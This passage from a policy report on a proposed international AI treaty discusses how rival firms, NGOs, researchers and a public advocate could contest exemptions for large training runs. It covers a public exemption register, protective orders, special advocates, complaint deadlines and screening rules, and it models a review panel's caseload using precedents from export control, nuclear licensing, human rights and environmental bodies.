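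This arrangement might prevent the rival from pointing out a misleading answer from the applicant. Commerce initially gave applicants no chance to rebut objections to their tariff exclusion requests, and later had to add a round of rebuttals and another of replies. An AI panel could get some of the same benefit by sending the rival specific questions whenever the applicant disputes the rival's facts, leaving out anything that would reveal the applicant's methods.

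These safeguards could be added to the rule for rivals as follows:

> An objecting firm must (1) name its competing products, any exemptions it holds or is seeking, and anyone who has paid for the objection; (2) certify that it has included the facts it knows that weaken its case, and state when it learned the facts it relies on; and (3) accept no more than its documented expenses in return for withdrawing an objection or agreeing not to file one. The applicant must not offer more. The review panel may question the firm and test its claims, but the firm is not a party and may not see the applicant's file. The panel's examination of a serious doubt continues even if the firm withdraws its objection. If a firm knowingly makes a false statement, or keeps raising points that the panel has already rejected, the panel must publish that finding and may require the firm to seek permission before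 objecting again.

The permission requirement should expire after a year or two. Perhaps only a few laboratories can recognise a misleading application, so the panel should not ignore any of them for long.

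## Publishing enough for a complaint to be possible

Under the suggested rules, a rival firm would identify the part of the exemption test that a project fails, and researchers would give a technical reason to doubt the application. Neither can do so without knowing what the exemption body approved and why. The draft AI treaty would let the technical body keep all of that secret, so a right to complain also needs a public register of exemptions.

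### What a complainant has to know

A complainant first has to know that the exemption exists. The holder's name matters because much of the public evidence will be about the firm, such as its job advertisements and earlier papers. If the size and purpose of the training run are published, outsiders can ask whether such a model needs so much computation. If they know the exemption's conditions, they may notice when the firm breaks one. Without the exemption body's reasons, they can only guess where the decision was weak, and may complain about a point the body has already checked.

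Some of the file must stay confidential. Article VIII of the treaty forbids governments to publish or share prohibited research. An exempt run would use only approved techniques, but the way a firm combines them and some of its test results could still help someone else train a banned system. If the drug-discovery model learned to write good software from a small amount of code, the public would want to know, but a full account would show others how to repeat it. The firm's trade secrets and the details of how it protects the finished model from theft should also stay confidential.

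### A register entry for the drug-discovery model

The details in this entry are invented. "Summarised" means the public sees a less precise version of something the review panel can read in full.

| Field | Published entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The firm's name, its main owners and the country where it will train the model | Open | Outsiders can look for other evidence about the firm |
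| Dates | Application published 1 March; exemption granted 12 April; expires 12 October | Open | Complainants need to know their deadlines |
| Size | 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the limit | Open | The total does not help anyone copy the model |
| Purpose | Proposing drug molecules and predicting how they behave in the body | Open | This is the claim that complainants will test |
| Training data | 75% molecular structures and laboratory results, 15% scientific papers, 10% computer code | Summarised | The mix suggests what the model may learn, but the exact data sets would help others copy it |
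| Training method | "Approved techniques only" | Closed | The details could help others build a banned system |
| Tests during training | Writing software and long-term planning, every two weeks, pass or fail | Summarised | Outsiders can notice a missing test, but full results could show how an ability arose |
| Conditions | Training pauses if the model fails a test; the firm may not release the model | Open | Outsiders can watch for breaches |
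| Security | Nothing | Closed | The details would help thieves |
| Reasons | Eleven pages, with two paragraphs blacked out | Open, apart from the marked passages | Complainants need to know what the exemption body relied on |
| Closed documents | A list of 14 documents, with the length of each and the reason for closing it | Open | Anyone can argue that a document should be open |

The size of the training run and its data mix are most useful together. If 10 percent of the data is computer code and the firm divides its computation in proportion to the data, the model will get 3×10^23 FLOP of training on code, 30 times what the treaty allows without approval. Even 1 percent would be three times the limit. The register should therefore list every kind of data that will get more than 10^22 FLOP, about a third of 1 percent of this run, so that a firm cannot hide its code under "other".

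Whether a model is narrow depends heavily on its training data. Firms will say that even a rough breakdown of that data is a trade secret, and they will often be right, but a firm that wants an exception to a ban on everyone else can reasonably give up some secrecy in return.

### Export licences without a register

Export controls also forbid an activity and then permit it case by case, but outsiders seldom contest a licence because they seldom hear of it. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 736*, information from licence applications stays secret unless the Secretary of Commerce approves its release. An NGO that tracks nuclear proliferation sued for such data and lost when the D.C. Circuit held in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003) that Congress had deliberately made the data confidential. In another case, available on Justia, the department withheld even the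 names of licence holders, arguing that a name combined with other available facts could reveal competitively significant information.

An AI register would have the same drawback, since competitors would learn what the drug-discovery firm was building. But outsiders can hardly contest an exemption if they don't know who holds it.

The American secrecy rule withholds information only from the public. According to the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, Commerce may pass the information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A provision reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires confidential reports to Congress that list the applicant, the item, the end user, the estimated value and the decision. These reports contain most of the fields a public register would need, so compiling one would not be difficult.

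British practice is similar. In *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, let the government withhold details of licence applications because companies had supplied them in confidence.

Officials also tend to claim more secrecy than the law gives them. According to WorldECR (2025), an American court found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had taken "too expansive a view" of which documents a statute protected. The bureau had also withheld top secret documents by asserting, without explanation, that their release would cause grave damage. An exemption body should have to give a specific reason for each document it withholds, and the review panel should be able to reject that reason.

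### Protective orders

A protective order lets named people read secret documents if they promise not to pass them on. The FCC's *Protective Order* (2026), for the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and TEGNA, limits access to the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts who take no part in their clients' business decisions. An NGO's own lawyers and experts count as outsiders if they meet the same condition.

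People who intend in good faith to object can apply to read the file before deciding what to argue. The firm must also file a redacted public copy with the same page numbers, and FCC staff must approve in advance any use of the highest level of secrecy.

The US International Trade Commission uses similar orders in import disputes. Its *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) states that the commission can bar anyone who breaks one, along with their partners and employer, from practising before it for up to seven years. The summary covers only four cases from that fiscal year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *APO Violations in AD/CV, IPR Cases Can Yield Sanctions*. The low number could mean that lawyers mostly comply or that the commission seldom catches violations.

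Protective orders work less well when many people want access. Next TV's *Outside Parties Seek Inside Look at Charter-TWC* reported that the satellite broadcaster Dish, two trade groups and the NGO Free Press all signed up for access in one merger. In two other merger reviews, the FCC received 266 objections to people who had asked to see confidential documents. It decided that considering them all would take too long, so it cut the process short. Courthouse News reports that the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision because the FCC had not done enough to prevent harm from disclosure. Commenting on the same case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2015) noted that one document released by mistake was still online. It also warned that outsiders who could search so many contracts by computer might learn about the whole industry.

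Objections also cause delay. Under the Nexstar order, a firm has three business days to object to a reader. If FCC staff reject the objection, the firm has ten more business days to appeal to the commissioners and, if the commissioners refuse, another ten to ask a court for a stay. A firm that used all this time could keep a reader out for 23 business days, even if the FCC ruled instantly each time. By then, the 30 days suggested for rivals' objections to an AI exemption would be over.

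For AI, the greater problem is that an expert can't forget what they have read. A lawyer has little use for a television contract after the merger, but a researcher who has studied a training method could use it for years, perhaps in a country outside the treaty. A ban from appearing before the review panel would hardly deter them. Outside experts, whether from a rival or an NGO, should therefore not see training methods. The redacted copies and the advance approval of secrecy are still worth adopting.

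### Summaries of secret evidence

In EU anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices, a firm that submits confidential information must normally add a summary detailed enough for others to understand the substance of what it submitted. For example, the summary might show a fall in sales from €80 million to €60 million as an index falling from 100 to 75. If the secrecy is unjustified and the firm still refuses to provide a summary, the European Commission may disregard the information.

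That sanction would work well against an AI applicant, which needs its evidence to prove that the model is narrow. But a firm that writes its own summary can leave out whatever hurts its case, and readers cannot check. For the drug-discovery model, the technical body should therefore compare the published data mix with the data themselves.

### Special advocates

Some British court cases involve evidence that the government considers too sensitive to show the other side. In a closed material procedure, the judge and a special advocate see this evidence, but the excluded party and their usual lawyers do not. The special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded party's interests. The UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) explains that once special advocates have seen the evidence, they need permission to consult the person they represent. The government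 also checks their messages for security.

This restriction could do a lot of damage in an AI case. Suppose the drug-discovery firm told the exemption body in confidence that its model needed computer code to run chemical simulations. The university group might know at once that this was false, but the special advocate might not be allowed to ask the group.

Special advocates can still get secret material partly disclosed. In the High Court case *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), advocates for Afghan families reached an agreement with the inquiry that led to public summaries of some closed material, which the claimant could then use.

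The British system nearly broke down for lack of support. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, announced that they would accept no new appointments. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) attributes their decision to years of government neglect. Parliament had required a review after June 2018, but the government did not commission it until 2021 and had still not answered the review's 20 recommendations. Pay rates had not changed since 2001.

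The government responded the following month. It accepted several recommendations, including a formal way to agree on messages without going to court each time, but refused to let special advocates take part in settlement talks. McCullough, a special advocate who had pressed for the review for years, reacted with "profound disappointment" in *Washed-up* (2024). At least one new advocate has joined since, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General* (2025).

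### An exemption for fighter jet parts

In September 2024 the UK suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because ministers saw a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. They exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet unless the parts were identifiably going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, was able to challenge this exemption in court because ministers had announced it to Parliament, with reasons, on the day they made it.

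In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025), special advocates took part, and the judges wrote a short secret judgment as well as a public one. They refused permission for the claim because it could not overcome the "high hurdle" to challenging a decision that ministers thought vital to national security. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November (*Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, 2025).

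The main obstacle seems to have been judges' reluctance to question ministers on international security, rather than secrecy. The government openly accepted that F-35s might be used in serious violations, but argued that cutting off the parts would do even greater harm to international security. Al-Haq's case still brought out policy documents in court, and Mondaq's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* reports that members of Parliament have been studying them.

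The same could happen with a military AI exemption if the test let the exemption body weigh danger against need. The treaty should make safety and need separate requirements. The review panel could then accept a defence ministry's claim that it needed a model, but decide for itself whether the model was safe.

### Military and intelligence projects

The draft treaty allows inspectors to rely less on physical inspection of sensitive data centres and more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues expect that some armies and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone still verify what these bodies are doing. A government with an exempt military project would probably also want to keep it off the register.

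However, the United States and China can each veto exemptions, so both would already know about the project. The United States could therefore hardly claim that a register entry would reveal it to China. Other countries and criminals might learn something from the entry, which is a good reason to hide the project's location and perhaps its purpose. But the public has most reason to worry when both governments want secrecy, because their vetoes are then a weak check.

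A minimal entry might read:

> This United States defence exemption covers between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. It was granted on 12 April and expires on 12 October. The 31 documents on its purpose, data and conditions are closed to the public. The public advocate has read the complete file and has not requested a review.

An NGO could do little with this entry alone, although it might notice that military exemptions had doubled in a year. Only someone with access to the file could contest the project itself.

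### A public advocate

A standing public advocate could see every file and request a review on the public's behalf. Unlike a special advocate, who represents someone already involved in a case, a public advocate would not need a client and so could challenge an exemption that no outsider had noticed.

California's Public Advocates Office plays a similar role for utility customers. It argues for them before the state's utility regulator and can demand documents from the companies. The US court that oversees intelligence surveillance can appoint security-cleared outsiders to argue for privacy, but they cannot bring a case. The AI advocate would need the power to bring cases, because the governments that wanted an exemption would not challenge it.

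The advocate could read the files under the same conditions as the technical body's staff, who have supervised, logged access to training data and code under Article IV. The Pentagon would probably refuse to show a project to a Chinese national, and China would treat Americans the same way, so the office would need staff from several countries. A government could reject a particular staff member but not the office.

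An advocate who spends years reading secret files alongside the officials who wrote them may come to think as they do. A single fixed term would help, as would a ban on working for applicants afterwards. The Director-General should not choose the advocate, and the fund that pays for the review panel should also pay for the advocate.

A salaried advocate would also gain less from finding an error than a rival firm would. The office could be required to write down the best case against every closed exemption, which would make it harder to approve a file without much thought. It should request a review only when it finds that case convincing, because a panel would learn nothing from the complaints if it received one about every military project.

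Outsiders could help the advocate by sending evidence and suggesting tests. The advocate should be free to ask them technical questions once the review panel, rather than the government concerned, has checked that the questions don't reveal confidential information.

### When the clock should start

If the period for complaints ran from the date of the decision, an exemption body could avoid complaints by publishing late. The EU prevents this by letting the eight weeks it gives NGOs run from publication. But a body might still not publish, even when the law requires it to. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the Trump administration of breaking the law to conceal a court's criticism of its surveillance.

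An AI exemption should take effect only when its complete entry is on the register, and the period for complaints should start on the same day. The applicant would then press the exemption body to publish promptly, because it wants to begin training.

When part of an entry is published late, the period for complaints should restart only for that part. Suppose the entry for the drug-discovery model first lists "10% other data", and the exemption body corrects this to "10% computer code" a month later. The NGO should get a new period to complain about the code, but not about the size of the run, which it has known from the start.

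Exemptions can also change while a complaint is pending. Al-Haq went to court in December 2023 over earlier licensing decisions. After a judge approved the closed procedure in June 2024, ministers announced the suspension and the F-35 exemption the day before a hearing. Al-Haq's written case grew from 40 pages to 220. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, Chamberlain (2025) allowed only the challenge to the new decision to proceed. An AI exemption body could avoid review by making small changes to an exemption whenever someone complained, unless complaints about the unchanged parts could continue.

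The rule might read:

An exemption takes effect only when the exemption body has published the exemption's complete register entry. Complainants then have 30 days to request a review. If the body later adds, corrects or changes an item, a new 30-day period begins for complaints about that item, and pending complaints about other items continue. The public advocate's 30 days begin when the advocate has access to the complete file. If the holder withheld or misstated an important fact, complainants may request a review at any time while the exemption lasts.

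This would give the exemption body a reason to keep doubtful items confidential, because releasing one later would invite new complaints. The advocate should therefore be able to ask the review panel to release such items. American rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by CustomsMobile, similarly provide for decisions on whether the national interest requires making company secrets public.

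## Screening complaints and handling their number

A public register would help outsiders write better complaints, and probably more of them. AI models can turn a register entry into a detailed objection in minutes, so somebody could contest every exemption with little effort. The suggested standing rules would prevent much of this by requiring an NGO to name its funders, a researcher to find a co-signer, and a rival firm to name a person who will swear to the facts. Someone still has to screen the remaining complaints before the review panel spends weeks on each.

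Any filter will reject some sound complaints and admit some worthless ones. The review exposes the worthless ones, but a wrongly rejected complaint may never be noticed because nobody examines its substance.

### Deadlines and forms

A deadline is the easiest filter to apply, since a clerk can do it, but it admits hasty guesses and excludes people who learn something important too late. For example, an engineer might leave the drug-discovery firm two months into the training run and report that the model writes software surprisingly well. The suggested 30-day limit would exclude that complaint unless the firm had misstated something. The exception suggested for rival firms, which covers facts they could not have known in time, should therefore apply to everyone.

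Required forms can also screen out many complaints. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against 46 European states. In 2025, its staff closed 8,300 files before they reached a judge, about one for every four that did. According to the court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), 93 percent of the closed files failed the court's rule on what an application must contain, and the rest were closed because the applicant sent the form late or not at all.

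Whether a complaint is missing a document has little to do with whether it is right. Strict forms mostly hurt people without lawyers, and they no longer do much to stop careless complainants, who can use an AI model to fill in every box. An AI exemption panel would receive far fewer complaints than the European Court of Human Rights, so it could ask for whatever is missing and give the complainant a few days to reply.

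### Evidence and nuclear "contentions"

In US nuclear licensing, anyone who wants a hearing must submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that something is wrong with the application. The contention must state the exact issue, explain its basis, fall within the scope of the case and matter to the decision. It must also cite facts or expert opinion and identify the part of the application it disputes. At this stage, the petitioner must show a genuine dispute but does not have to prove the claim. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened these rules in 1989 because poorly supported contentions had delayed hearings. There seem to be no reliable overall figures on how many contentions its judges admit.

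The university group in the drug-discovery case could meet most of these requirements. It might point to the register's figure of 10 percent computer code and cite published chemistry models that needed no code. Opponents of a nuclear application can quote the page they dispute because these applications are largely public, but part of an AI exemption's file may be closed. In that case, the complainant should only have to name the closed part and give a technical reason to doubt it.

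Congress and the White House want nuclear hearings to finish sooner. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gives the NRC two years after accepting an application for review to complete public licensing hearings, and an executive order of May 2025 sets a target of 12 to 18 months for licensing decisions. Contested cases have generally taken much longer, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC issues final rule revising certain rules of practice* (2025) describes an early set of changes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made without inviting public comment, even though one of them concerned public access to documents. The NRC's later rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), relaxed the requirements for hearings that it holds even when nobody objects.

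The largest proposal is the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (March 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would largely keep the current tests for standing and contentions but change the deadlines significantly. Judges now decide whether to admit a contention before they consider whether it is right. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that the proposal would merge these two stages, so both sides would submit evidence at the start and have fewer chances to demand documents from each other. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports that independent judges would still preside, and that the NRC expects the changes to save $51.7 million by 2030.

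Merging the stages saves time when both sides have evidence. But an AI developer applying for an exemption would hold nearly all of it, so the complainant would have to argue the whole case before seeing that evidence. An AI panel should therefore keep the two stages separate. The complainant would first raise a serious doubt, as in the EU's internal review, and the panel would then collect the evidence itself.

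### Prior remedies and trivial complaints

International courts usually require complainants to try their national courts first, which gives a government the chance to correct its own mistake. But this rule shuts out people who cannot afford a lawsuit or cannot wait for one. Ombudsmen similarly require people to complain to the public body first.

An AI treaty should not require either step. National courts would probably have no power over an exemption granted by an international body, and a developer could complete much of a training run during even a month of correspondence. The complainant could instead put questions to the exemption body while the complaint proceeds. A clear answer, for example that the "computer code" consists entirely of scripts for chemical simulations, might persuade the university group to withdraw its complaint.

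A seriousness threshold is meant to exclude trivial complaints. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, can reject a case if the applicant has suffered no "significant disadvantage". A test of personal harm like this one would exclude almost every complaint about an AI exemption. The screener could instead ask whether the complaint, if correct, would change the exemption or its conditions. This would exclude a complaint about a wrong date on the register but might admit one about an undisclosed source of training data.

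This filter is dangerous if the screener relies on the exemption body's description of the project. A screener who thinks medical models are harmless would then dismiss the complaint that the drug-discovery model is not really medical. The screener should therefore assume the complainant's specific factual claims are true, as the FCC does at the first step of its test for petitions to deny.

### Strasbourg's 160,000 cases

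In 2011 the Strasbourg court had more than 160,000 pending cases, most of which had no chance of success. Protocol 14, an amendment to the court's founding treaty, came into force in 2010 and lets a single judge reject a clearly inadmissible case, which previously took three judges. Judges never do this in cases against their own country, and the applicant cannot appeal.

By the end of 2016 the number of pending cases had halved to 79,750. It fell to 53,450 by the end of 2025, a level the court had last seen in 2005. Single judges decided 27,488 cases in 2025, about 71 percent of the total.

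For years, the court sent rejected applicants a standard letter that did not explain what was wrong with their case. Since 2017 it has sent a signed decision, usually with brief reasons, but applicants still want more explanation. In the *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli* (2026), the moderator raised this with the court's president, Mattias Guyomar, who pointed to the number of cases that single judges handle. Spending one more hour explaining each decision would take about 18 full-time lawyers. An AI panel that rejected 60 complaints a year would need only 60 hours, so its caseload would not justify withholding a fuller explanation.

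Short rejections also make mistakes harder to find. María Cruz Achabal Puertas complained that Spanish police had tortured her, and the court rejected her complaint in a brief letter. She then went to the UN Human Rights Committee, which decided that the letter was too short to show that the court had properly examined her case. In 2013 the committee found that Spain had violated the ban on torture and ill-treatment.

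The court also saves time by joining similar cases. In 2025 it decided 7,011 applications in 914 judgments, an average of nearly eight per judgment. Grouping is safer than rejection because it excludes no one, but an unusual point can be overlooked among the common ones. For example, the panel might miss the university group's doubt about computer code if most of the other complaints are about the model's size. The panel should therefore list and answer every distinct point in a group.

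In a lead case, the court decides one complaint and expects the government to settle the rest in the same way. In 2009 it used this method for complaints from Ukrainians whose government was not obeying its own courts' judgments. Ukraine did not solve the problem, and thousands more people complained. In 2017 the court removed more than 12,000 of these cases from its list in a single ruling and passed them to the governments' committee that supervises compliance. This accounted for about half of that year's fall in pending cases, but the applicants still had not received the money they were owed.

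Since 2021 the court has also moved some important cases ahead of others. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026) reports that the average time to examine these cases fell from 64 months to 28. An AI panel could prioritize complaints about training runs that are largest or closest to finishing.

The backlog is growing again. The European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) puts it at 59,800 at the end of October, 12 percent more than in January. Much of the increase comes from pending cases against Turkey, which rose by 4,600 between January and the end of May, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey tops ECtHR docket with 23,050 pending applications*. An AI panel's backlog could grow in the same way if the exemption body misread "medical technology" in every case and kept doing so after losing one.

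### The UN committees' unfunded backlog

Ten UN committees, known as treaty bodies, monitor human rights treaties, and most of them can take complaints from individuals. Their secretariat's *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026) counted 1,604 registered complaints pending in January, of which 845 were ready for a decision. Another 616 were waiting for further analysis or registration.

According to a 2025 UN report, the committees adopted 210 decisions on complaints in the latest reporting period. If that period was a year, they would need more than seven years at that rate to clear the complaints already registered, even if no more arrived. But they registered 306 new ones in 2025. ISHR, a human rights NGO, reported the secretariat's estimate that clearing the 1,913 complaints outstanding at the end of 2023 would take 6.65 years.

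Lack of money is a major cause of delay. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that the UN cancelled about 40 percent of the committees' scheduled meeting time this year, which postponed decisions on more than 100 complaints. According to a joint NGO statement, ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026), the funding formula pays for 1.3 hours of meeting time per registered complaint but does not cover the work before registration, which takes an average of 6.8 hours. The UN has also cut 18 posts that support the committees.

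Kemileva (2019), in *UN inefficiencies undermine effective handling of individual petitions*, cites a UN estimate that staff need about 70 weeks to prepare 23 complaints, or about three weeks each. She also puts the number of incoming communications at about 30,000 a year, though nobody knew exactly because the secretariat had no system for tracking them. Most of the preparation and filtering happens outside the meetings, where the public cannot see it, so an AI panel should publish how many complaints it receives, how many it rejects and on what grounds.

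The committees have started to use shortcuts. Their chairs recommended a written procedure for repetitive or plainly inadmissible complaints. Under this procedure, a draft decision can pass without discussion if no member objects. The secretariat reviewed progress on the recommendation at the UN's *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026).

ReliefWeb reported that the Human Rights Committee dealt with 51 complaints in 22 drafts at one session in 2025. The Committee considered the substance of 26 and found violations in 25. Complaints that pass screening thus seem mostly sound, and people with sound complaints suffer most of the harm from the delay.

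### Complaints written by AI

AI has already increased the number of complaints that some public bodies receive. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent from 2,264 the year before. The office attributes part of the rise to AI tools that refer people to it, and has adapted its working methods. It opened 492 inquiries, up from 415. That is about 6 additional inquiries per hundred additional complaints, compared with 18 inquiries per hundred complaints in 2024. Either the new complaints were weaker or the office could not investigate many more.

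Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, estimates that its workload has grown by 70 percent in three years, partly because of generative AI. The Next Web's *AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years* (2026) reports that the commission received 44,039 filings in the ten months to April, nearly matching the record total for the whole previous financial year. The commission has announced a review of its procedures.

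It is hard to tell how much of such increases AI has caused. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent on a year earlier. In Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, the authority says that AI-written complaints can include irrelevant material or legal arguments that do not apply. But in Insurance News' *Cost-of-living crisis drives rise in ombudsman caseload*, the authority's head, David Locke, attributes much of the growth to household money troubles.

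AI also makes each complaint slower to handle. The law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* notes that these complaints are often longer than others and take disproportionate staff time. *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (Wagiet, 2026) reports that the country's financial ombudsman has a particular problem with information that looks factual but is wrong. The public services ombudsman's office in Wales, which also links AI to a surge in cases, has asked for a 5.4 percent larger budget, Cwmbran Life reports.

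An AI panel should not reject complaints because a model wrote them. A researcher in Nairobi may need a model's help to write in English, and a model might find a flaw that everyone else has missed. The panel should instead limit complaints to five pages and require a named person to confirm that they have checked every source. The panel could also use AI, for example to sort complaints by the points they raise. It should avoid relying on a single company's model, since that company may be the applicant or its competitor.

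### Fees and deposits

A fee would deter people who send hundreds of AI-written complaints, but even a small one might also deter an NGO or a pair of researchers, who gain nothing personally from a successful complaint. A $500 fee would make no difference to the rival laboratory in the earlier example, which stood to gain $5 million from an objection. The Fair Work Commission charges about A$90 for a dismissal claim and has still had record numbers of filings, probably because people who have lost their jobs hope to win much more than that.

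A refundable deposit is fairer, particularly if it applies only to frequent complainants. Anyone could file three complaints a year for free, then pay a $500 deposit for each further one. The panel would return the deposit if the complaint passed screening. Somebody who filed 400 complaints in a year, all of which failed screening, would lose almost $200,000. The panel would have to treat organisations with the same funders as one complainant, or funders could avoid the deposits by setting up more organisations.

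### A screening rule

Summary rejection is the most powerful filter because one person can end a complaint without a review. It should have narrow grounds, and somebody should check for mistakes. The FDA's power to reject delaying petitions at once did little to discourage drug companies, so speed alone is not a reason to make the grounds broader. A rule for AI exemptions might read:

> A screener who had no part in granting the exemption must examine each complaint within five working days. The screener may reject a complaint only if it (a) is late, unless it relies on facts the complainant could not have known in time; (b) lacks a required item that the complainant has not supplied within three working days of a request; (c) would not change the exemption or its conditions even if its specific facts were true; or (d) repeats a point the panel has already answered and adds no new facts.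 The screener must tell the complainant which ground applies and why. The panel may group complaints about the same exemption but must answer every distinct point. Each year the public advocate must re-examine at least 20 rejected complaints, chosen at random, and publish the number of mistakes.

If there were only 20 rejections in a year, the advocate would check them all. The third ground needs the most attention, because the screener has to judge which claims would matter if true.

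### A caseload model

A simple model can show how many complaints a panel could handle. All of its inputs are illustrative, although some come from the bodies above. Suppose 200 exemptions a year draw an average of 0.5 complaints each, or 100 in total. Screening takes 7 hours per complaint, close to the UN figure. The screener rejects 60 percent, between the Aarhus committee's roughly 35 percent and the Strasbourg single judges' 71 percent. A full review takes 120 hours, or about three weeks. The panel has four staff who each spend 1,500 hours a year on complaints, or 6,000 hours in total.

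Screening then takes 700 hours a year and the 40 full reviews take 4,800. The total of 5,500 hours is just within the panel's capacity, and there is no backlog after three years. But complaints will not arrive evenly. If ten came in one week and four passed screening, those four reviews would take the whole team nearly five weeks.

The next table shows the effect of a fivefold rise in complaints. The rows with grouping assume four complaints per exemption, a figure between the UN session's average of about two per draft and Strasbourg's nearly eight per judgment. The rows with weaker complaints assume that only 10 percent of the additional 400 pass screening, in line with the European Ombudsman's recent experience. Staff screen all complaints first and spend the remaining time on reviews.

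| Scenario | Complaints per year | Reviews needed per year | Reviews completed per year | Reviews waiting after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Five times as many complaints | 500 | 200 | 21 | 538 |
| The same, with grouping | 500 | 50 | 21 | 88 |
| Additional complaints are weaker | 500 | 80 | 21 | 178 |
| Weaker complaints, with grouping | 500 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

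If the number of complaints rises fivefold, screening takes up 3,500 of the panel's 6,000 hours, and the panel completes about half as many reviews. At about 860 complaints a year, it would have no time for reviews. Someone who wanted to protect a bad exemption could therefore flood the panel with complaints about other projects.

Doubling one input at a time from the starting point shows which of them matters most.

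| Input doubled | Hours needed per year | Unfinished work after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 11,000 | 15,000 hours |
| Share that pass screening | 10,300 | 12,900 hours |
| Hours per full review | 10,300 | 12,900 hours |
| Hours of screening per complaint | 6,200 | 600 hours |

The number of complaints matters most because it increases both screening and reviews. The panel can't control how many people complain, but grouping complaints lets it do one review where it would otherwise do four. Screening time hardly matters when there are few complaints but becomes important when there are many. With five times as many complaints, the panel could complete 42 reviews a year instead of 21 if sorting software and a page limit cut screening time from 7 hours to 2.

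The panel could also hire more people. To keep up with five times as many complaints without grouping them, it would need 19 staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3.8 million a year, or $19,000 per exemption. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3, which used about as many FLOP as the drug-discovery model would, at a little under $6 million. The suggested application fee could cover the whole panel at about 0.3 percent of that cost. Finding 19 people who can judge a training run and do not work for an applicant would be harder than paying them. Grouping complaints would reduce the number needed to seven.

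## Deciding a complaint and acting on the result

Once a complaint has passed the screener, somebody has to decide whether the exemption should stand, and somebody has to act on that decision. Governments have often let outsiders complain but kept control of what happens next. Two long-running procedures show how, one for complaints about environmental enforcement in North America and the other for complaints about World Bank projects.

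### Complaints that wait for a vote

Canada, Mexico and the United States set up the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC) alongside their 1994 free trade agreement. Any person or NGO can complain to its secretariat that any of the three governments, not only their own, is failing to enforce its environmental law. The CEC reported that a Mexican living in Chiapas filed a complaint in October 2026 about American protection of the gray wolf.

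The secretariat screens the complaint, asks the government for a response, and may then recommend a "factual record", an investigative report that sets out what happened but does not rule on whether the government broke the law. CEC explains that the secretariat can prepare one only if at least two of the three members of the CEC's Council, the countries' top environmental officials, instruct it to. If the accused government objects, both other members therefore have to vote for the record.

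CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters*, a slide presentation, counts 116 complaints and 29 factual records up to 28 November 2025. The Environmental Law Institute's review, CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), found that 39 percent of complaints from 1995 to 2000 led to a factual record, compared with 14 percent of those from 2013 to 2018. The later figure covers only 14 complaints, two of which were still open.

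The Council has also narrowed and delayed complaints. One complaint alleged that the United States never enforced its migratory bird law against loggers. In 2001 the Council let the secretariat investigate only two incidents, which the complainants had offered as examples of a nationwide policy. In 2003 it postponed its decision on a complaint about logging in Ontario until the secretariat had "sufficient information".

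More recently, the Council has blocked investigations by not deciding. In November 2025 seven recommendations were waiting for its instructions, six about Mexico and one about Canada. The oldest concerned a section of the Tren Maya, a railway on the Yucatán Peninsula. The complainants argued that Mexico had split the project into segments and so never properly assessed their combined effect on the environment. CEC's *Tren Maya* (2022) shows that the secretariat recommended a record in April 2023, nine months after the complaint. By July 2026 the Council had not responded. Under the earlier trade agreement, CEC's *Guidelines for Submissions on Enforcement Matters under Articles 14 and 15* gave two and a half years as the expected maximum for the whole process.

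The Council behaves differently when a record is ready to publish. Publication also used to need a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 the secretariat publishes a record unless at least two Council members object, according to GNHRE's *Reflections on the Commission for Environmental Cooperation’s Citizen Submission Process*. The secretariat has since published records on Mexico's protection of the loggerhead turtle and of the vaquita, a porpoise with fewer than ten survivors. These cases are not fully comparable with the pending investigations, because the Council had already agreed to investigate both. Still, the same governments that leave investigations pending by not acting have let records appear by not objecting.

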